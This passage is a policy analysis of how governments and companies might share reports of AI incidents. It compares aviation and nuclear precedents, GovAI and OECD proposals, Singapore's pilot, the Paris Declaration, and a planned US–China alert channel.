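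The exchange has gathered a few thousand reports since it began, fewer than ASRS now receives in a month. The comparison is a little unfair, since ASRS takes raw accounts from individuals while the nuclear system takes finished analyses from governments. But an operator, a regulator and a national coordinator must also each pass on a nuclear report, and any of them may prefer not to. Restricting who can read the reports makes candour less risky, but some risk remains. A government that sends little can usually still read what others send.

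It is also uncertain whether the exchange has made reactors safer, because people who learn of a failure elsewhere may not act on it. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety systems, and regulators abroad knew about it. Yet when the tsunami hit Fukushima in 2011, most of the emergency generators there were still in basements, where they flooded.

### What nine industries have in common

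Wei and Heim looked for patterns across aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare in the United States. They compared reporting systems on seven points:

1. what the system is meant to achieve
2. who reports, and to whom
3. whether it covers safety, security or rights
4. whether it takes only actual harm or also near misses and hazards
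5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. who may know the reporter's identity
7. what the recipient does with the report

A reporting system's purpose tends to determine the rest of its design. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from accountability, which means making someone answer for past harm, and find that few systems serve both. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which mostly cover severe harm, while bodies that cannot punish anyone tend to run the voluntary ones. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that make its own work look bad.

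Containing harm is a separate goal from learning lessons and holding somebody responsible. Wei and Heim come closest to addressing it when they suggest that companies report grave AI incidents shortly after discovery and add details later, so that officials can decide whether to respond. An AI treaty would therefore need to separate at least three purposes, since its members would want warnings, lessons and somebody to hold responsible.

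Most of the incidents people can learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. A system that collected only reports of major harm would have missed more than 99 percent of these incidents.

Copying ASRS may not reproduce its success. NASA also runs a rail version with similar confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some then left because they thought it ineffective. Participation is probably low because a railway has to sign up before its workers can take part, whereas any pilot can write to NASA. If AI companies had the same choice, the most careful ones might join and the others stay out.

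Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete hard and have been unwilling to share the technical details that others would need to learn from incidents. American airlines also run some of their reporting programmes jointly with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Close cooperation between companies and officials helped in aviation, but in AI it might lead a regulator to serve the industry it oversees.

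### One channel for two jobs

A treaty could have a single form, which the home state must send within 24 hours and which must explain the cause. By the first evening the company may know which computers its agent touched, but it may need a month to work out why. It would then have to miss the deadline or guess. OpenAI waited in the Medicare case even without such a form.

A company that fears fines or lawsuits will leave out the details that would teach others most, such as an alarm that on-call staff decided to ignore. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but the ASRS numbers support the same conclusion. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records,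 which would leave less to learn from even if the firms were later compelled to report.

A shared channel also confuses the recipients. Southland's duty officer needs to know within minutes whether a message calls for action. If the same inbox also receives hundreds of reports of harmless near misses, an urgent message may wait, as OpenAI's email did at Services Australia.

The main drawback of splitting the channels is duplicated work. Wei and Heim mention that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. Two channels with different purposes seem manageable, but there is a danger that each government will add its own version of both.

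### The case against confidentiality

A company that reports its failures only to a confidential office may escape the consequences, because its customers go on trusting it and its victims never learn whom to sue. Exposure also prevents harm by putting pressure on companies, and a confidential system gives up some of that pressure. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

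The objection is stronger for AI than for flying. Pilots who hide a dangerous habit could die from it, so they have their own reason to fix it, while executives whose AI agent breaks into a foreign port's computers are in no physical danger. ASRS also protects individuals who could lose their licences, and a similar rule is harder to defend when it protects a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

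Confidentiality may not be possible for AI incident reports. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and an expert could often guess which of them had written an anonymous report. States would be even easier to identify. If a report came from "a country with advanced AI agents" other than the United States, American officials would have little doubt which country had written it.

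Still, without any protection companies may report very little, and regulators cannot punish a company for an incident it keeps secret. The best compromise seems to be a firewall with exceptions. A body with no power to punish would receive the learning reports, and regulators could not use them. But the firewall would protect only the report, so a regulator that obtained the logs by its own means could still act on them. American law treats air accidents similarly. Courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a suit for damages, although they can use many of the facts its investigators gather.

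The rule should not cover deliberate wrongdoing, which ASRS and the EU regulation also exclude. Nor should it cover an incident with an identifiable victim, who needs the facts to claim compensation. Safe harbours for companies raise the same issue. If an analyst reading a learning report finds a continuing danger, such as an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, the analyst must be able to warn those at risk without naming the source. ASRS already sends the FAA alerts of this kind. Each further exception makes engineers less willing to report, so negotiators would need to keep the list short and settle it before the first report arrives.

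### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its policy brief, published in September 2026 after the summer's break-ins, GovAI objects that investigations of those incidents were voluntary and too limited to answer important questions. Even the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI's recommendations are for the EU and American states, so the last column below shows how much each would leave unsolved between countries.

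| GovAI's recommendation | Problem it addresses | What remains across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Laws wait for harm | The home state need not pass the reports on |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Research exemptions | Military systems |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | The company decides what outsiders see | Foreign governments may not get the findings |
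| Make agents easier to trace to their developers | Victims cannot tell whose agent it was | Models that anyone can download and run |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Companies lose or never make the records | The records sit in the home state |
| Try out safe harbours | Early, candid reports bring punishment | Other countries can still punish |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Nobody acts on reports | Rivals learn as well |

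The recommendations for independent investigation and for candid early reports are in tension, since a company may say less if it expects an investigation to follow. In aviation, the body that investigates cannot fine anyone, which eases the tension. Companies under investigation also have a reason to cooperate, because those that take part in the safety board's inquiry get to see the evidence.

Near-miss reporting and shared lessons would help most with learning. Tracing agents would help more with containment, because a victim would know whom to call. Together, the recommendations would leave the home state much better informed. Southland would benefit mainly when its own companies were in the industry that developers share their lessons with.

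### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. The meeting followed up on *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the President of the Republic of Finland. It involved the European Commission and 22 countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

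Wong took aviation as the model. He said most information about the safety of advanced AI models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses that use them also encounter "serious failures or near misses that reveal significant risks". Many of these trigger no existing duty to report. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it. The pilot would let them "test what works, identify the practical difficulties, and build confidence" before considering anything wider.

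EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that participation would be voluntary and that the exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities. Finland and Norway promised talks among experts but set no timetable, and their joint statement did not record anyone's acceptance of the pilot.

The most promising part is the appeal to users. A hospital or bank that reports a chatbot's failure usually has less to lose than the chatbot's developer, and it can report even if the developer would rather not. User reports could also even out an exchange in which a few countries send reports and many receive them. Singapore builds few of the most capable models, but its ministries and companies use them every day, so it would have reports to offer a partner that also wanted to learn. Among countries in that position, sharing reports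 through the pilot looks close to a coordination problem.

The proposal does much less about the developers. A user can describe what an agent did, but seldom why, and will never see a failure inside a laboratory. The proposal doesn't reward a developer or its home state for supplying that information, and it doesn't stop a member from reading everyone else's reports and sending none. A voluntary pilot is a reasonable way to start finding out which categories and safeguards work. But it may attract mainly states that already trust each other, so its success would be weak evidence that rivals would join.

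### A common form from the OECD

Countries that wanted to run the pilot could base their form on an existing framework. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 items for an incident report. They began with 88 items from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept ten because at least three of the schemes used them, and added 19 to fill gaps. The framework also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

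The framework requires a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that built it are optional. Northland could therefore file a complete report on the port break-in without revealing whose agent it was or which country it had entered. Omitting these details is sensible in a learning report, but a containment report without them would lack nearly everything Southland needs. The framework also sets no deadline for reporting.

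Two of the compulsory items fit badly with confidential learning. Submitters must give details such as their role, email address and affiliation, which could put off the engineer who found the port logs unless the recipient removed those details, as NASA does. The required supporting material is easy to provide when newspapers have covered an incident, but for a near miss that nobody else knows about, the only material may be the company's own logs. The optional items include steps to reproduce the incident, which would help attackers as much as they would help other developers test their systems.

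The form was not meant to settle such questions. Perset and colleagues describe it as a data format that complements national rules, and they let other reporting systems make more items compulsory. It solves a coordination problem, because countries that each defined severity differently could not compare or combine their reports. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD's introduction for general readers, opens with a woman caught up in a scam involving a fake Brad Pitt, the sort of incident a victim can speak up about. But a common form does not change the reasons a company or state may have for keeping quiet.

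### The Paris Declaration

Twelve days after Wong spoke, nine governments and nine companies took up some of the same ideas in Paris. The governments included Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the United States, China, Singapore or Google.

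The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include some near misses. They commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to creating one.

Having the companies sign alongside governments is useful because companies are usually the first to know about an incident. But the declaration promises them no protection for candid reports, and it calls for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A company's lawyers would want to know whether its reports could become evidence under those frameworks. The declaration also puts rapid alerts and incident classification under a single commitment, so the signatories have yet to decide whether the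 office that receives urgent alerts should also gather lessons from incidents.

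## The alert channel between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration, but six weeks earlier they had agreed to set up their own alert channel. The channel is the closest thing yet to a test of whether rivals will tell each other about AI incidents, but it has produced no results so far because neither government has publicly put it into operation.

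### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed.

Donald Trump took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Five days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold talks but did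 not mention a protocol. In July, the two sides had still not decided who would attend. China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, according to Quartz (2026).

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This omission probably helped, because the two governments would have struggled to agree on anything that included chips.

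Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries "established" a dialogue that would next meet "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed to establish one that would next meet "in November 2026". In both texts, the countries only agreed to establish the incident channel, so neither text created it.

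The texts also use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) use "AI". The difference may only reflect what each government wants to tell its own public. But it could matter if officials have to decide whether the channel covers an incident, because a simple program that steers a drone off course is clearly AI but much less clearly super intelligence.

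An incident involving a drone might belong in a different channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

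Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. In an interview the next day, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the alert channel.

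### What the two governments have settled

Very little about the channel is public. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 18 November, Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, was still waiting for progress on "making that channel a reality". Since then, there has been no public sign that either government has named an office to receive alerts or sent an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

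American descriptions of what would trigger an alert have changed. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The White House fact sheet then referred to "SI incidents" without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a government's own models. Under the November wording, the home state would report what its companies' systems had done. Under the September wording, a government might also report an attack by criminals who used somebody else's model. The port break-in might qualify under any of these descriptions or none, depending on how serious officials consider the theft of passwords.

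No published text requires either side to send an alert. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and calls it a **confidence-building measure**, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to start a conflict by accident.

### The design from IAPS

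The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, designed a possible channel before the September agreement. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel between U.S. and Chinese civilian agencies. It would cover only risks that both countries share, such as theft by outsiders, criminal misuse, malfunctions and loss of control. Officials would use it regularly.

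Most of these features reduce *c*, the harm that reactions to a report do to the sender. In a **bilateral** channel, one government receives the alert instead of a hundred, so a leak is less likely and the sender has only one reaction to predict. Elmgren and Koh also argue that a channel with few members has fewer competing political agendas.

Limiting the channel to shared risks excludes the messages that would be hardest to send. If a gang steals an American model, the United States can ask China for help without admitting to anything worse than poor security. Elmgren and Koh would handle attacks by states through other mechanisms and restrict the channel to technical facts, leaving out arguments about who was responsible. An official could then report that an AI agent was attacking power stations in several countries without waiting to establish whose agent it was.

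Voluntary alerts are easier to approve because sending one is not an admission that a treaty applied. A ministry's lawyers have less to check, and sending one alert does not oblige the government to send another. Japan may have had a similar reason to report Fukushima under the nuclear convention's voluntary article.

Civilian agencies are better placed than armed forces to say that something was an accident. A message from a foreign general about a computer intrusion may look like part of an operation. Military contacts are also more likely to stop when relations worsen. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models.

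Routine use makes each alert less alarming. If the two offices speak only in emergencies, ministers will treat any call as an emergency. If they exchange technical notes every month, an American official can mention odd traffic from a test without implying a disaster, even before the company is certain what happened. Staff would also discover that a phone number had changed before they needed it in an emergency.

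Elmgren and Koh also want formal recognition, with provisions for renewal, which might have saved the Geneva dialogue. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, places the alerts inside a standing dialogue in which the two countries would also agree on definitions and review incidents afterwards. That would increase *a*, what a state gets back for reporting, because the state that sent the alert might learn from the review what its agent had done in the other country.

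### What a voluntary channel leaves out

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and calls for "an urgent large-scale response". The port break-in wouldn't qualify, and the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins probably wouldn't either. In most incidents that do qualify, the home state needs help or fears a dangerous misunderstanding, so it would usually want to report them even without a channel. A channel would make those reports faster and clearer, but it would do almost nothing about an agent that has already stopped or a failure inside a laboratory.

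A state that keeps quiet about such an incident has not broken any promise, so *s*, the penalty for hiding, is close to zero. The repeated game also no longer discourages hiding, because neither side can accuse the other of cheating if all alerts are optional. Suppose China learned in 2027 that an American company had hidden a break-in at a Chinese hospital. China could complain, but American officials could truthfully answer that they had never agreed to report it.

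A binding duty would solve only part of this, because it would still depend on someone discovering the hidden incident. Two governments that distrust each other would also take years to negotiate it. Elmgren and Koh think it better to start now with something easy to set up than to improvise during a crisis, and they would expand the channel's role later. This seems right, as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof that there were no incidents.

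Each government must also learn of incidents from its own companies before it can warn the other. Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic reporting is still weak in both countries but argue against waiting for it to improve. Al-Sayed considers a state-to-state channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them to account. That goes too far, since a government that knows of only some incidents can still warn of those. But Al-Sayed is right that such a channel could draw attention away from the companies' own failures.

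### Earlier channels between rivals

The best-known precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through Western Union, and the ambassador hoped that the messenger would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl" (Lawfare). The agreement grew out of an American working paper of December 1962, which noted how easily one side can misread the other's behaviour (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

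A hotline lets leaders talk but doesn't oblige them to report anything. The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, does require reports. Article 2 requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. Article 3 requires each country to tell the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create the same risk. Article 4 requires advance notice of some missile launches.

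The agreement has no inspectors, and each side judges for itself whether an incident could lead to war. It could work without inspectors because a government that has lost control of a missile has a strong reason to explain what happened. The reporting formula treats this kind of incident, a military failure that could look like an attack, as the easiest case. In October 1986, five months after Chernobyl, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Moscow told Washington within about a day that there was no danger of an explosion or a launch. The submarine was on the surface, close to the American coast, so Moscow could hardly have kept the fire secret.

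Article 3 would be worth copying for AI. It covers what a country itself detects, so the sender does not have to admit a failure. China could tell the United States that it had found an agent resembling an American model inside its electricity grid, and ask about it before retaliating. China would give up much less by sending such a message than by confessing to a failure of its own, and the United States might be the only country with the records needed to answer.

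Supporters of an AI channel most often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, as a precedent. The centers, in Washington and Moscow, are staffed day and night and exchange short messages in fixed formats. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the United States and Russia sent more than 25,000 notifications about matters such as missile and bomber movements between 2011 and early 2023. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, it stopped most of those messages but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

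Binding treaties required nearly all of that traffic, so the centres did not depend on anyone volunteering information. Each side also had inspectors and satellites, which made a missing message easy to notice. An AI channel modelled on the centres would have similar offices and forms, but no treaty would require either side to use them. Elmgren and Koh propose regular exchanges to make up for this, though busy officials can let a voluntary exchange lapse much more easily than a legal duty.

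In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents. Its best-known use for this was in October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Moscow against interfering in the American election. That accusation was a legitimate use of the link, but a notification channel also needs governments to report their own incidents.

### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the United States called it a mistake. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered then and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The 1999 call is the closer parallel to an AI notification because the country that caused the harm was trying to explain itself.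 An alert fails if the affected state would rather show its anger or suspects that the explanation is false.

Defence officials have a separate telephone link, on which calls require 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh describe the link as dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China also cancelled several military dialogues after the Taiwan visit.

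Other evidence suggests that Beijing takes private channels seriously. In an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), the analyst Zhao said that China typically favours private, direct, bilateral communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation. This is consistent with the unanswered calls if Chinese leaders in 1999 and 2001 worried more about looking weak than about war.

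Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024. A forum for reviewing old incidents can survive such a gap, but an alert channel suspended in the same way would be unavailable when relations were worst and an accident was most likely to look like an attack.

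The channels that lasted carried many routine messages that both sides wanted. The Soviet Union and the United States equally needed to know about each other's missiles. Officials could handle the messages without asking a minister, and suspending them would have hurt both countries. The US–China hotlines carried little except crisis calls, so a government could show displeasure by leaving a call unanswered and lose little by doing so.

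### Fear of a misunderstanding

Both governments have reasons to want AI alerts. For example, neither gains if a criminal gang obtains a model that can attack banks everywhere. Elmgren and Koh point out that Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials and experts on both sides, that Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and that China's 2025 emergency response plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

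Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing base their case for a channel on the risk of misunderstanding. A paper from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a researcher at the centre who thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic but favours narrow work on shared risks, including a way to communicate about incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the centre's deputy director, Xiao (2026), argues that such cooperation can exist alongside competition.

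The reporting formula can show how large this fear must be. Take the port break-in with its usual invented numbers (*c* = 10, *a* = 2, *s* = 5, *q* = 0.2), but let the two countries be the United States and China. Silence now carries another risk, that the affected state notices the intruder and takes it for an attack. Let *n* be the chance that it notices, *w* the chance that it then misreads what it sees, and *L* the home state's loss from the crisis that follows. If an alert would prevent the misreading, the home state should report when

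*a* + *qs* + *nwL* ≥ (1 − *q*)*c*.

The first two terms come to 3 and the right side to 8, so *nwL* must be at least 5. With *n* at 0.4 and *w* at 0.1, *L* must be at least 125, or 12.5 times the harm from an ordinary angry reaction. A military crisis between nuclear powers would easily be that bad. But a crisis is unlikely to start because a port finds that an intruder has accessed its passwords, and if *w* is only 0.01, *L* must be at least 1,250. The fear of misunderstanding is therefore a strong reason to report an agent in a power grid or a missile warning system, but a weak reason to report most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

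The receiver also has to believe the alert. If alerts prevent only half of the misreadings, the required loss doubles to 250. Tension makes a misreading more likely, which strengthens the case for reporting, but it also makes "our agent did this by accident" harder to believe. Regular contact between the same technical staff would probably do more to make alerts believable than a better telephone line.

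### Rivalry over chips and capability

Despite these shared fears, each government suspects that the other will use what it learns, with China gauging the American lead and the United States tightening chip controls. In one interview, Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous", said that attackers are using them, and called the American lead the best defence against them. Chinese officials therefore seem unlikely to volunteer information about an incident involving a Chinese model unless it also threatened China.

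The two sides may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the 2024 dialogue partly as a way to support the wider relationship, as climate talks had been, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that values a channel as a sign of good relations has a reason to suspend it when relations are bad. Elmgren and Koh add that China has sought concessions for taking part in bilateral mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel the risk about equally, so that neither can use the channel as leverage.

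Outside observers are divided. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make stability more durable. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, called the alert mechanism a precedent that other countries may follow. EconoTimes reported doubts from two others. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two countries could begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust might hold them back.

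LaRoche's objection is the easier one to meet, because both governments would gain from agreeing on definitions and could do so without revealing an incident. Chan's is harder, because the technical information that two rivals can safely exchange is, almost by definition, about incidents that embarrass neither of them.

### Countries outside the channel

The 1971 agreement had been in force for nearly 15 years when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, but it gave Sweden no right to be told about the accident. It covered weapons rather than power plants, and only two governments had signed it. An AI alert channel between the United States and China would similarly give Australia no right to be told about a break-in at one of its agencies, even though the AI agent responsible would probably be American or Chinese.

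Other countries would still benefit if the two powers stopped a dangerous agent early or avoided a war over a misunderstanding, but an alert could leave those countries worse off. Suppose the United States warns China that an agent is spreading through a flaw in widely used software. Until the software's maker releases a fix, two governments with formidable hackers would know about a weakness in computers in other countries. The channel's rules should therefore require that the maker be told about the flaw at the same time, and set a deadline for warning other governments.

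The United States is unlikely to replace the channel with something wider. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026) and urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A bilateral channel suits the American position because it creates no international body and no rules for companies. Singapore's pilot is voluntary too, but the White House might still object to a group of countries agreeing on which American incidents count.

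Elmgren and Koh would let more members join later. The Cold War agreements spread instead when other countries signed their own with the Soviet Union. France signed one on nuclear accidents in 1976, and Britain followed in 1977. Both had nuclear weapons, so Moscow had reason to want their warnings in return, but most countries today have few warnings about AI to offer.
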